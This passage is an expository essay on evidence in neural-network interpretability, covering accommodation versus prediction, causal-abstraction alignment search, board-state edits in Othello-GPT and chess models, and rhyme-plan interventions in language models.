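John Maynard Keynes called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". In his view, people who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have some other reason for it, and that reason is what makes it better supported. Colin Howson made the same point using probabilities. Suppose one hypothesis predicts a result outright, while another does so only after someone sets a free parameter to match. If the two were equally probable before anyone set the parameter, the second with its parameter fixed is less probable than the first, because it makes an additional claim. The first hypothesis's advantage therefore comes from its higher prior probability. Howson also gives a case in which evidence used to construct a hypothesis clearly supports it. Someone draws tickets from an urn many times, replacing each one, and then proposes that the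 proportion of black tickets in the urn is close to the proportion drawn.

Maher replies with a thought experiment. One person watches 99 coin flips, recites the results and predicts heads for the next flip. Another predicts all 100 flips in advance and gets the first 99 right. Most people would trust only the second person about the last flip, even though both now endorse the same sequence. Maher argues that the second person almost certainly has a reliable method, since the chance of guessing 99 flips correctly is (1/2)⁹⁹. Marc Lange noticed that the difference in trust almost disappears if the flips strictly alternate between heads and tails, because then anyone can see a pattern that will probably continue. Worrall (2014), in *Prediction and accommodation revisited*, concludes that Maher has not found any scientifically significant way in which the order of theory and evidence counts.

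The likelihood view seems right about the order, but on that view how the researcher found the hypothesis can still matter, because it changes what the evidence is. If a researcher trains a map until it passes a set of swaps, the evidence is that a search through a large family of maps found one that fits. That result may be almost as probable when the hypothesis is false as when it is true. In that case the likelihood ratio is close to 1, whatever it would have been if the researcher had fixed the map beforehand.

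### How an intervention result can be accommodated

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, show how far this can go. In distributed alignment search, the researcher first transforms an activation with a reversible function, then swaps the part of the transformed vector that stands for a variable, and finally reverses the transformation. Most researchers use a rotation for this, but the theory of causal abstraction permits any reversible function. Sutter and colleagues prove that without a limit on the function, any algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with any network that solves the task, provided that

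- the possible inputs can be listed, as strings of text can;
- the activation at every layer still identifies the input exactly;
- at every layer, each possible output has some activation that produces it;
- the network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.

Roughly, the proof works because the transformed activation still contains the whole input, and for any output the algorithm requires, some activation produces it. A sufficiently complicated function can link the two so that every swap gives the predicted result. The function exploits exact knowledge of the network, which Sutter and colleagues compare to extreme overfitting. They argue that the assumptions about activations nearly hold in practice, partly by proving that a transformer with random initial weights almost surely keeps every input distinct if it computes with exact numbers.

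The proof only shows that such functions exist, so the researchers also tried to learn them. They trained a small network to decide whether two pairs of vectors are both equal or both unequal. With rotations, interchange accuracy for the natural algorithm was high in the early layers and fell in the third, which might suggest where the network computes the equalities. With a flexible nonlinear function, accuracy was near perfect at all layers, so it no longer suggested a location. The flexible function also reached over 80% accuracy on a network with random weights.

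They then tested Pythia, a family of open language models, on completing a sentence with the name of the person who receives something. The algorithm first determines the order in which the two names appear and then picks one of them. The flexible function reached 100% interchange accuracy on untrained models of every size they tried, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. It also aligned the algorithm, though less accurately, with the two smallest models after training, which never learn the task. The largest model starts to solve the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the most flexible function they tried on it matched the algorithm almost perfectly from the start. Because untrained networks can also score this well, such a score is no evidence that a trained network uses the algorithm.

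However, one algorithm for the equality task, in which the network copies the first vector before computing the answer, stayed at about 50% with every function. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited size of their functions, not to the network.

Votsis's *Objectivity in Confirmation* quotes Worrall making a similar complaint about scientific theories in general. Worrall argues that if having the right consequences were enough, the evidence could never favour one core idea over another, because any core idea can be built into some system with those consequences.

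### Restricted maps and held-out edits

Researchers usually restrict the maps to linear ones. In the largest Pythia model, the accuracy of linear maps roughly followed the model's own performance during training and came close to perfect only at the end. Sutter and colleagues have an intuition that this favours linear representations, but say they can't justify it formally. The linear maps also sometimes scored higher on the task than the model, so they too may have learned part of the task.

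An independent argument for linearity is that if a simple linear function can read a variable from an activation, later parts of the system can probably read it easily too. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) calls this plausible and reports no known case of a pretrained language model representing a causal variable nonlinearly, although small recurrent networks that learn to repeat sequences do so. Restricting the search to linear maps may therefore be a reasonable bet for language models, but researchers could miss a variable that the model represents nonlinearly.

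Requiring the map to be linear doesn't rule out accommodation either. *Parasite Features* (2026) reports that some linear maps link causally unrelated features so that together they imitate the hypothesised variable. In one task, the search found a pathway through which the gender of a sentence's subject controlled whether the verb was singular or plural. Rotations alone missed meaningful representations in tasks that needed a more expressive map, but a broader class of linear maps made spurious pathways like this one more likely.

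Testing a map on edits that weren't used to fit it is a more direct answer, but it depends on which edits the researcher holds out. Sutter and colleagues measured all the accuracies above, including the 100% on untrained models, on held-out swaps from the same kind of data as the training swaps. When they fitted the flexible function on one set of names and tested it on another, it failed. A random sample of held-out swaps therefore checks only whether the map works on similar swaps. The held-out edits need to contain values or combinations that the fitting never covered. Repeating the whole search on an untrained copy of the network also helps, because if the copy scores as well, the score reflects the map's flexibility.

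Edits to unreachable states are an extreme kind of held-out edit, since swaps between ordinary inputs provide no training data for a sum of 25. Restricting the map to be linear also helps here, because a linear map fitted to the sums from 0 to 18 determines which activation should represent 25. A flexible nonlinear map is not constrained outside the range of its training data, so if the edit fails, a researcher can always find another map that matches the first on the ordinary sums and gives the right result for 25.

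Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025) describe the general form of this problem in *What is causal about causal models and representations?* A causal model makes predictions about actions only once someone has specified which actions count as which interventions. If the specification is circular, for example because an edit counts as "setting the sum to 25" only when it has the effect the model predicts, no experiment can refute a model that fits the ordinary observations. To avoid this, the researcher has to choose the edit before seeing its effect, as Nanda and colleagues did by taking the direction of each edit to Othello-GPT from a probe.

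Even if the researcher fixes the edit in advance, a failed prediction is hard to interpret. Suppose the adding network answers 24 where the hypothesis predicts 28. The network may not be adding, or it may be adding but representing large sums along a curve instead of a straight line, in which case the edit did not set the sum to 25.

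## What happened when a game-playing network's board was edited to impossible positions?

The rules of Othello determine which moves are legal on any arrangement of discs, including arrangements that no game can produce. If a network picks its moves using an internal record of the board, a researcher who edits that record can predict which moves should follow. The first clear test of this kind used Othello-GPT.

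### From move lists to a board

Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board, which starts with four discs in the centre. A move is legal only if it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times in a game, so the move that filled a square doesn't determine the square's current colour.

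Li and colleagues trained the network only to predict the next move, using 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, with one token for each of the 60 squares that players can fill. The network never received the board or the rules, and nothing in its input indicated that C4 lies next to B4. On games outside its training data, its top prediction was almost always legal, whereas an untrained copy's was illegal 93.29% of the time.

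The researchers then trained probes to read each square as black, white or empty from the activation at the last token. Linear probes got more than 20% of squares wrong at every layer, not much better than the 27% to 29% on an untrained network. A nonlinear probe with one hidden layer got only 1.7% of squares wrong after the seventh of the eight layers. The same kind of probe never got below 25% on the untrained network, so training had made the board readable.

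### How the edit works

To edit the board, Li and colleagues kept the probe fixed and changed the activation. They picked one square and a new state for it, for instance black instead of white. They then calculated a loss *L*, which measures how far the probe's reading is from the edited board, and moved the activation *x* repeatedly in the direction that reduces it:

x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x,

where α is the size of the step. The outcome depended little on the size or number of these steps. The list of moves that the network received stayed the same.

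The researchers edited the network's activations after layer 4, let layer 5 compute, edited its output in the same way, and continued through layer 8. A single edit was not enough because later layers still took in information about the original game from the earlier tokens. In one example, the researchers flipped the disc on C4 after layer 5, but after layer 6 the probe read the original colour again. Repeating the edit at the later layers prevented this.

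The starting layer also mattered. Li and colleagues suggest that an edit in the first few layers disturbs activations that don't yet hold a reliable board. An edit in the last layers changes what the probe reads, but leaves the network too few layers to work out the new moves. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* compares the layers to scratch paper, with several layers building up the board while others already use it. On this view, controlling the board may require editing several layers, even though one may be enough to read it.

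### Two test sets and one error measure

Li and colleagues tested 1,000 edits that produced positions reachable by legal play and 1,000 that produced unreachable positions. They considered the second set the stricter test because nothing in training resembles those boards. A network that relied on similar positions from training should do worse on them.

To score an edit, they counted the legal moves on the edited board, called this number *N*, and took the network's *N* most probable moves. Then

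error = (illegal moves among the *N*) + (legal moves missing from the *N*).

Suppose the edited board has four legal moves, C5, D6, E3 and F4, and the network's top four predictions are C5, D6, E3 and G2. The error is 2, because G2 is illegal and F4 is missing. The number of illegal predictions always equals the number of missing legal moves because both lists are the same length, so the error is always even. For comparison, the researchers also scored the unedited network's predictions against the edited board.

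| Test set | Mean error without the edit | Mean error with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Boards reachable by legal play | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Boards unreachable by legal play | 2.59 | 0.06 |

An average of 0.12 errors over 1,000 edits to reachable boards is 120 errors in total. Since errors come in pairs, at most 60 of those edits produced any errors, and at most 30 of the edits to unreachable boards did.

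This is a strong result, but the measure makes the task easier in two ways. Editing one square changes the set of legal moves by only 2.12 squares on average, so even the unedited network gets most of the moves right. The measure also supplies the number of legal moves, so the network doesn't have to separate legal from illegal moves by a clear margin. Li and colleagues partly addressed the second problem by comparing the network's probabilities with an even spread over the legal moves, and found a similar trend.

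The lower error on unreachable boards doesn't show that the network handles them better. The difference is 60 errors in total, and the two sets may not be cleanly separated. Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026) report in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators* that the original implementation doesn't guarantee that an edited board is reachable. They trained their own network on Othello, flipped one disc after 20 moves of a real game, and sorted the edited boards by whether a legal game could produce them. They scored each edit on the squares whose legality it should change, from −1 (the network's moves fit the old board) to +1 (they fit the new one). The average score was −0.93 without an edit and between +0.81 and +0.83 with three editing methods, all of which worked on both reachable and unreachable boards.

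### A linear code for "mine" and "yours"

The failure of the linear probes raised doubts about the original experiment. A nonlinear probe might compute some of the board itself, and gradient steps through the probe can tailor each edit to the particular activation. Such an edit might work for reasons largely unrelated to how the network stores the board.

Nanda and colleagues removed much of this doubt by labelling discs as "mine" or "yours", which is how Othello-GPT records them, instead of black or white. Because the players alternate, a black disc is "mine" before one move and "yours" before the next, so no single direction can represent "black" throughout a game. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) reports that linear probes using the new labels were more than 99% accurate from the end of the fourth layer onward. In *A Model of Understanding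 in Deep Learning Systems*, the philosopher David Freeborn (2026) explains that this matters because a linear probe can succeed only if the network already keeps the information as a separable variable.

The edit also became much simpler. It adds the same direction in every game, so it can be tailored far less to any particular game. When such an edit produces the right moves across many games, the most likely explanation is that the direction's meaning roughly matches its label.

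A direction that successfully edits the board may not be the exact one the network uses, because somewhat different directions can work too. *MetaOthello* (2026) repeated the linear edits, including some that erase a disc, on transformers that had learned two versions of the game. A probe trained on the standard game could edit the boards of another version about as accurately as that version's own probe, even though the two probes' directions were only moderately similar.

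### One edit or several?

Brodjian and colleagues found that a single linear edit is enough if it is made at the right layer. Edits worked best after layers 4 and 5 and failed from layer 6 onward. They infer that the network compresses the list of moves into a board by its middle layers, and that the later layers compute the legal moves from this board without going back to the earlier tokens.

That seems to conflict with the C4 example, in which the next layer restored the old colour, but the size of the edit may explain the difference. Brodjian and colleagues tried a range of sizes and reported the best one, and experiments on chess also needed larger steps for single-layer edits than for repeated ones. A large edit can outweigh whatever the next layer copies back from earlier tokens, but it takes the activation further from its natural value. *MetaOthello* warns that intervening at every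 layer may push too hard, and repeated edits also overwrite anything the later layers would have added to the board. Both methods test how the network uses a board, not how it works the board out from the moves.

### Networks that store a board but don't use it

Brodjian and colleagues also trained the same architecture on simpler versions of Othello, and most of their edits to those networks failed. These failures make the success on the standard game more informative.

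In one version of the game, trapped discs never change colour, so every game fills the same checkerboard in a different order, and a disc's square alone determines its colour. A linear probe recovered the board perfectly, but so did a probe on an untrained network. Every method of editing barely changed the predicted moves, with scores between −0.93 and −0.97. The network does not need to represent colour separately from position, and the training data contain no evidence about which moves would be legal if a disc had the other colour.

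In a second version of the game, a player may place a disc next to any disc of their own colour, and trapped discs still flip. Edits along the probe's directions scored at most +0.35. The researchers got better results with an inverse map, a small network that computes an activation to represent a given board. They trained it only on ordinary pairs of boards and activations, never on the effects of edits. It scored +0.78 on reachable boards and +0.61 on unreachable ones, so the unreachable boards were harder in this version.

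A third version combined both changes. The inverse map failed on this version when fitted to all stages of the game together, but it scored +0.86 when fitted to a single stage. No game could have produced any of the edited boards, so that was not why the other edits failed.

The training games matter as well as the rules. Li and colleagues also trained a network on about 112,000 championship games by human players, and its top prediction was illegal 5.17% of the time. The linear edits of Nanda and colleagues worked poorly on this network. According to Cao and colleagues, Vafa and colleagues found that the network trained on championship games predicted a move after one opening but not after another that led to the same board. It also produced mostly invalid games when the researchers replaced a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones. The network trained on random games didn't have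 these problems.

### Deleting a chess piece

The poor results on human games might have come from the small number of games. To find out, Karvonen (2024) trained transformers with 8 and 16 layers on 16 million human chess games from the website Lichess, as described in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*. The networks read each game one character at a time in standard notation and learned to predict the next character. In a random sample of 100 games played by the network, each game differed from every game in the training data by the tenth turn.

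Karvonen trained linear probes to assign each square to one of 13 states, which are the six kinds of piece in each colour and an empty square. They were 99.1% accurate on the smaller network and 99.6% on the larger one, against about 75% on untrained networks. For the intervention he took 5,000 positions and, in each, followed these steps:

1. Sample the network's next move, for instance a pawn from C2 to C3.
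2. Delete that pawn from the real board and work out which moves would then be legal.
3. Subtract the probe's direction for "my pawn on C2" from the network's activations, leaving the text of the game unchanged.
4. Sample five moves from the edited network and check them against the board without the pawn.

| Network | Legal on the original board | Legal with the piece deleted |
|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, no edit | 99.9% | 40.5% |
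| 8 layers, no edit | 99.8% | 41.0% |
| 16 layers, edited | 85.4% | 92.0% |
| 8 layers, edited | 81.8% | 90.4% |

The rise from about 41% to over 90% is large, but an internal board isn't the only possible explanation for it. Without the edit, most of the illegal moves are attempts to move the missing piece. Any edit that stopped the network from moving that piece would remove them, even if the network didn't represent the square as empty.

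The first column provides better evidence. The edited networks made more moves that were illegal on the original board, which Karvonen attributes to pieces moving onto squares that are occupied on that board. For example, a queen on D3 moves to C2, where the pawn used to be. At least 6.6% of the larger network's sampled moves were legal only on the edited board (the gap between 92.0% and 85.4%), as were at least 8.6% of the smaller network's. These moves are explained by a board on which C2 is free, but not by a ban on moving the pawn.

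Most of Karvonen's edited positions are probably less unusual than those in Li and colleagues' second set. Captures are common in chess, so many boards with one piece missing could come up in another game. He didn't separate reachable from unreachable positions. The main novelty is that the edited board conflicts with the text of the game.

The edits were also less precise than those in Othello. In one example, deleting the C2 pawn made the other pawns less distinct in the probe's output. On the smaller network, editing a single layer gave 7.7% to 85.5% legal moves, depending on the layer. Karvonen also tried many edit strengths for each move, looking for one that made the network's moves legal, which raised the rate to about 98%. He presents this as an upper limit. It adds no evidence for the hypothesis beyond the 92%, because he chose the strengths that produced the legal moves the hypothesis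 predicts.

Research on other chess networks suggests that the link between a network's internal board and its moves can be weak. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) describes a search for legal sequences of moves that make a network predict an illegal one. Attacking the board probe was not an effective way to find them. Training the network together with a board probe also made almost no difference to how often it followed the rules, and the probe's reading was closer to the true board than the network's predictions were. This evidence is less direct than an edit and comes from different networks, so it doesn't overturn Karvonen's result, but it is consistent with the roughly 8% to 10% of moves that remained illegal after his edits.

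### Which explanations the edits rule out

Five accounts of Othello-GPT could explain its legal play on ordinary games.

| Account | Prediction for reachable edits | Prediction for unreachable edits | Do the results contradict it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It recalls sequences of moves | Old moves | Old moves | Yes |
| It represents a board but doesn't use it | Old moves | Old moves | Yes |
| It stores whole boards with their legal moves | New moves | No reason to expect new moves | Yes, but only in the second test set |
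| It applies many rules that each read a few squares | New moves | New moves, if the rules cover every line | No |
| It applies one general procedure to the board | New moves | New moves | No |

There was evidence against the first account even before any board was edited, because the network made legal moves on openings that Li and colleagues had removed from training. The second account could have been true, as the checkerboard version of the game shows, but the results on reachable boards were enough to reject it.

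Unreachable boards are needed to refute only the third account, which was not very plausible to begin with. The twenty million training games, of up to 60 moves each, contain at most 1.2 billion boards, while the network has about 25 million parameters. It could not have stored all of those boards, and it also plays well on new ones. Brodjian and colleagues tested a similar idea by overwriting the activation with the average from the ten training positions most similar to the target board. This never worked in Othello.

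Tests on unreachable boards therefore added less support than one might expect from how strange those boards are. They are evidence against rules that depend on peculiarities of legal play, but the odds changed most with the finding that editing the board changes the network's moves at all. These comparisons also assume that the edit acts on the board the network normally uses, and not through a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive in ordinary games.

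Freeborn finds the results of the edits to unreachable boards hard to reconcile with a network that merely memorises local correlations in the lists of moves. That seems right, but it leaves open the fourth account, in which the network represents the board and applies many small rules to it.

### Would a collection of local rules pass the same test?

There is good evidence that Othello-GPT contains such rules. Singh and colleagues describe an early-layer neuron that Lin and colleagues found in 2024. It marks B4, C4 and D4 as "theirs" if a player has just moved to A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. In layers 4 to 6, Lin and colleagues found neurons that respond to patterns that make a particular move legal.

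Singh and colleagues searched for more of these neurons automatically. For each neuron they trained a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the board, to predict how active the neuron would be. Each tree used at most four questions in a row, such as whether one square is empty and whether the next is "theirs". In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. The network's predictions stayed accurate when the researchers replaced the neurons with their trees, but performance dropped sharply when they removed the neurons instead.

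They also disabled the neurons for one pattern at a time and compared positions where that pattern made a move legal with positions where a different pattern did. For moves outside the central 4 × 4 squares, the move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34.4% of the first group and 7.9% of the second. The neurons contribute to the moves their trees describe, but in most cases the move kept more than a tenth of its probability, and Singh and colleagues conclude that they have not found all the mechanisms involved.

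A collection of separate rules could pass Li and colleagues' test. A move in Othello is legal if at least one straight line from the empty square runs through one or more of the opponent's discs to one of the player's own. Counting every direction and length of line gives 960 such patterns for the 60 squares that players can fill. A network with one rule for each pattern would predict the right moves on every board, reachable or not. It would compute the same function as a network with one general procedure, so editing the board could never distinguish the two by their moves. Distinguishing them would require examining how the later layers do the calculation, which Singh and colleagues attempted.

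An incomplete set of rules would make different predictions from the full rules, but flipping one disc is a poor way to reveal the differences. For example, a row might contain an empty square, three of the opponent's discs and then one of the player's own. The full rule involves all five squares, so four questions can't cover it. A shortcut might check only the empty square, the first of the opponent's discs and the player's own disc at the end.

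- If the researcher flips the first of the three discs, the move becomes illegal along this row under both the full rule and the shortcut.
- If they flip the second or third, the move stays legal under both, because the flipped disc now closes a shorter line.
- If they erase the second disc, the full rule makes the move illegal along this row, but under the shortcut it stays legal.

The shortcut would also go wrong in ordinary games whenever such a line has a gap. That would seldom happen late in a game, when few squares are empty, which is also when the network is least reliable. Cao and colleagues found that the total probability it gives to illegal moves stays low for most of the game but reaches 7.1% at move 58. Erasing discs from the middle of long lines would therefore test the rules better than flipping discs, and MetaOthello shows that erasing a disc is technically possible.

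Li and colleagues' maps of which squares matter have the same limitation. They made the maps by editing each square in turn and measuring how far the probability of a chosen move fell. For the network trained on random games, the squares with a large effect were almost exactly those that made the move legal. When a move trapped several discs in one line, only the first had an effect, and when it trapped discs along two lines, changing one line did not rule the move out. Both the full rule and the shortcut predict these results.

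The edits reveal even less about how the network works out the board. They replace the board at the last token after the early layers have built it, so the result would be the same whether those layers had followed the rules of the game or relied on a patchwork of neurons like the one that responds to A4. To test how those layers work, a researcher would have to edit the quantities they compute the board from, such as the signals for which discs have just flipped. Nanda and colleagues can also read those signals with a linear probe.

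## What happened when a new target word was put into a language model's rhyme plan?

Ordinary text doesn't have fixed rules like Othello's, so researchers who edit a language model usually can't work out which continuations would then be correct. Rhyming couplets are closer to a game because the first line fixes the sound the second line must end on, well before the model writes that ending. If the model keeps a plan for the ending, researchers know what the plan should contain and can predict the effect of changing it.

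In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tried this on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model Anthropic released in October 2024. They asked for a rhyming couplet and supplied the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Taking the most probable token at each step, the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

### Two ways to write the second line

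The model could have improvised this line, generating each word from the ones before and selecting a word that made sense and rhymed with "grab it" only when it reached the last position. It could also have selected "rabbit" before starting the line and then written towards it. The finished couplet would look the same either way.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, divide planning into two parts. In forward planning, an internal representation of a word causes the model to produce that word later than the next token. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to write a context that the word fits. Forward planning can occur without backward planning. Given "The capital of Texas", a model may already represent "Austin", and deleting that representation may stop it from producing "Austin" two tokens later. But the "is" in between doesn't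 depend on the plan, because a model can predict it without representing "Austin".

### Attribution graphs as a source of hypotheses

Lindsey and colleagues took their hypothesis from an attribution graph, which is a diagram of how features influenced one another on a single prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, explain how to build one:

1. Train a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that imitates the model's feed-forward layers using features, of which only a few are active at a time. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the feed-forward output of that layer and all later ones. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features.
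2. Run the model on the prompt. Keep the attention patterns from this run fixed, and add a correction wherever the transcoder's imitation is inaccurate.
3. Calculate how strongly each active feature directly pushes each later one. With the attention patterns fixed, this is the first feature's activation multiplied by a weight.
4. Remove the features and links that contribute little to the output, then group similar features and label them according to the texts that activate them.

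The corrections in step 2 make the rebuilt computation's output exactly match the model's on that prompt. The rebuilt computation may still use a different mechanism, so the researchers treat each graph as a set of hypotheses and test them by editing the original model. A graph also can't explain why the model attends to one position and not another, because the method takes the attention patterns as given. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the method gives satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they chose their published cases from among the successes.

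The graph for the carrot couplet led back to the newline token at the end of the first line, where features for the sound of "it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" before the model had written any of the second line. These fed features that promote "rabbit" at the end of the second line. The researchers had expected improvisation, with rhyme features and meaning features combining at the last word.

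### Four edits to the plan

The first edit suppressed the "rabbit" features at the newline. The model then ended the line with other rhyming words, such as "habit", much more often. The middle of the line also changed, because the "rabbit" features had promoted a comparison ("was like a") in the original couplet. Without them, the model wrote a transition that suited "habit". *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) quotes the resulting line as "His hunger was a powerful habit".

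In the second edit, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and injected a feature for "green" that had acted as a plan in a different poem. The feature responds to the word "green" in many contexts, including misspellings. "Green" doesn't rhyme with "grab it", but the edit made the line more likely to end with it.

The researchers then had the model rewrite the whole line 500 times under each edit, and found that it restructured the line to reach the new word. To see whether this held for other poems, they injected "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems. The line ended with the injected word in 70% of cases. With "green" injected after a first line about moonlight that ended in "light", the model wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green." One line they show as a success had "rabbit" injected but ends in "hare", so the feature may represent the animal as much as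 the word.

The last experiment applied the same intervention at different tokens. The intervention changed the final word only at the newline.

### How much did each prediction risk?

Lindsey and colleagues labelled and grouped the features before measuring the effect of any edit. The results are therefore use-novel, since the labels could not have been changed to fit them. However, some of the predictions were almost certain to succeed because of how the edits work.

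The researchers use a technique called constrained patching. They choose an intervention layer and hold the activations before it at the values the edit directly produces, so nothing in those layers can react to the edit in any other way. Suppose they suppress a feature in layer 5 and choose layer 10 as the intervention layer. If the graph shows that this feature directly increases another in layer 8, the layer 8 feature will fall by the amount the graph gives, because the predicted and measured drops come from the same sum. Agreement between the graph and the measurements before layer 10 is therefore guaranteed and isn't evidence about the model.

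After the intervention layer, the original model computes freely, and the prediction can fail in two ways. Mechanisms missing from the graph may overwhelm the direct effect, or a chain of several steps in the graph may not exist in the model. Lindsey and colleagues regard the effect on the model's actual output as the most important check, partly because it doesn't suffer from these artefacts. In the couplet, that output is a word the model writes several tokens after the edited position, so the prediction isn't guaranteed to hold for it.

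The riskiest prediction was that the line would end in "green". If the model improvises, it has no reason to use a word stored at the newline, and a word that breaks the rhyme would be a very unlikely ending. The result could also be explained without planning, if the injected feature simply makes the model more likely to say "green" whenever it can. The position test counts against this, because that effect should be at least as strong when the edit is made later in the line, closer to the final word.

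The position test does not rule out a subtler version of this explanation. Injecting "green" at the newline might set the topic of the coming line, and a line about green things is likely to contain the word somewhere. The examples make this less plausible, because "green" comes at the end even when the line has nothing to do with colour. One poem about a bot named Claude continued with "who tried to be helpful and green". Counting how often "green" appears in the middle of lines would test this more directly.

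Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. They suggest that the transcoder may miss some plans or that the model may not always plan. If the same proportion holds for the 25 poems, the 70% success rate means that at least a fifth of the injections (70% minus 50%) worked in poems where no natural plan was visible. The transcoder may have missed the plans in those poems, or the newline may be able to control the ending even when the model isn't using it for that purpose. In the second case, a successful injection at the newline doesn't show that the model normally plans.

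### Swapping Texas and reversing an antonym

Two other experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku show how much the strength of an edit matters. In one, the model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might first work out that the state is Texas, or it might have memorised a shortcut from Dallas to Austin. Lindsey and colleagues found features for California by running the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas. They then suppressed the Texas features in the original run and activated the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento", even though the prompt still mentioned Dallas. A shortcut alone can't explain this answer, but the researchers think the model also uses one alongside the two-step route.

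The same swap worked with features for places that are not US states, but the researchers had to inject some of them more strongly. They suggest that these features fit less naturally into the circuit that the prompt activates. This is about as close as the study comes to the impossible Othello boards. Almost any text is a permitted input for a language model, so few internal states are strictly unreachable, but a place that is not a US state is at least a value that does not naturally fit the prompt. The need for stronger injection suggests that the circuit is adapted to US states and does not look up the capitals of all places equally well. It also makes the result weaker evidence about ordinary processing.

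In the other experiment, the model had to give the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed a group of features that respond to requests for antonyms and substituted a group they had found on an English prompt asking for a synonym. The model then gave a synonym in the language of each prompt. They had to apply the synonym features at six times their activation on the original synonym prompt. The synonym began to overtake the antonym at about four times that activation, and this point was similar across the languages.

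The natural level may not be enough because the features capture only part of what the model uses to represent the request, so a stronger edit makes up for the missing part. Maar and colleagues scale up their own edits for a similar reason, saying that the extra size compensates for errors in a direction they estimate from examples. Alternatively, the strong edit may set off a process that plays no part at natural strength. The consistent threshold doesn't settle the matter, because all three languages could share an unusual process just as well as a normal one. The graph is also known to be incomplete here, because the antonym features affect the answer mainly by changing where the model attends, and attribution graphs leave out that kind of influence.

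Suppression has a separate problem because the researchers set the suppressed features to a negative multiple of their original value. The transcoder's features are zero or positive on any real text, so no prompt can produce these negative values.

### Steering rhymes in 23 open models

Anthropic does not publish the weights of Claude 3.5 Haiku, so outsiders can't repeat the experiment on it. Four papers from 2026 looked for the same behaviour in open models. Ameisen, who worked on the original study, co-wrote one of the papers.

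Maar and colleagues tested the most models, 23 from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. They did not use transcoders. For each of ten rhyme sounds, such as "-ight", they averaged the activations from 85 first lines ending in that sound. The difference between two averages gave a vector for changing one rhyme into the other. They multiplied this vector by 1.5, added it to the activation of a single token, and let the model write the second line.

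Adding the vector at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in all 23 models. Most models produced the new rhyme about as often as they had produced the correct one before. The words leading up to the rhyme changed too. Gemma2 9B, an open model from Google, had followed a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

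Steering at the newline had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. The researchers reported results for the layer and position that worked best in each model, so the success rates partly reflect selection. But selection can't explain why steering at the newline failed in most models even after a search through the layers.

An edit at the last word of the first line tests something different from an edit at the newline. The model gets the sound it has to rhyme with from the last word, so an edit there may only make later layers process the line as if it had ended in another sound. A model that improvised its rhymes would also respond to that edit, by finding a word that rhymes with the new sound. Lindsey and colleagues' claim concerned the newline, where the model had already turned the sound into candidate words.

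### A plan that probes find and patching doesn't

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) examined the newline directly in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, the largest with 70 billion parameters. They first trained linear probes to predict the rhyme word that the model would write, on average eight tokens after the newline. In the largest model of each family, probes at the newline were clearly more accurate than probes at the first token of the new line. In Gemma-3, this gap in accuracy grew from 0.11 in the smallest model to 0.38 in the largest.

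They then patched activations between first lines that differ only in the last word, such as "fright" and "fear", at one token position at a time. If the patched token controls the rhyme, the second line should rhyme with the last word of the other first line. They used five pairs and sampled 20 completions of each. The table shows the share of completions that rhymed with that other word when they patched every layer at the chosen token.

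| Model | Patch at the last word | Patch at the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B used the newline. When Ma and Rui patched one layer at a time, the newline's effect in this model peaked at 0.63 in layer 33 (95% interval 0.48 to 0.78). The interval is wide because the rate varied from 0.40 to 0.90 across the five pairs.

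In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, a probe could predict the coming rhyme from the newline, yet replacing everything at the newline made almost no difference. Ma and Rui suggest that the newline token may attend strongly to the last word, which copies information about the word's sound into the newline's activation. A probe can use that information to predict the future rhyme well. Later tokens don't have to use the copy, because they can attend to the last word directly.

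Hanna and Ameisen add a more general reason why a successful probe doesn't show that a model plans. If a model always counts 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe can predict tokens far ahead even if the model has no plan, because the later tokens follow from the current one. A probe that predicts a later word may therefore be detecting whatever determines that word, which in a couplet is the word at the end of the first line.

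Even for Gemma-3-27B, Ma and Rui leave open whether the model normally reads the rhyme from the newline or whether the newline affects the output only when patched. One of their results counts against the second possibility. Patching the last word works well in the early layers, but its effect collapses around layer 30, just as the newline starts to matter. If the later layers still took the rhyme from the last word, patching it there should still work. They also traced the transfer to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30, which copy rhyme information from the last word to the newline. Patching only these five along that route gave the wrong rhyme in 57% of completions, compared with none for randomly chosen heads.

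### When the effective position is the last one

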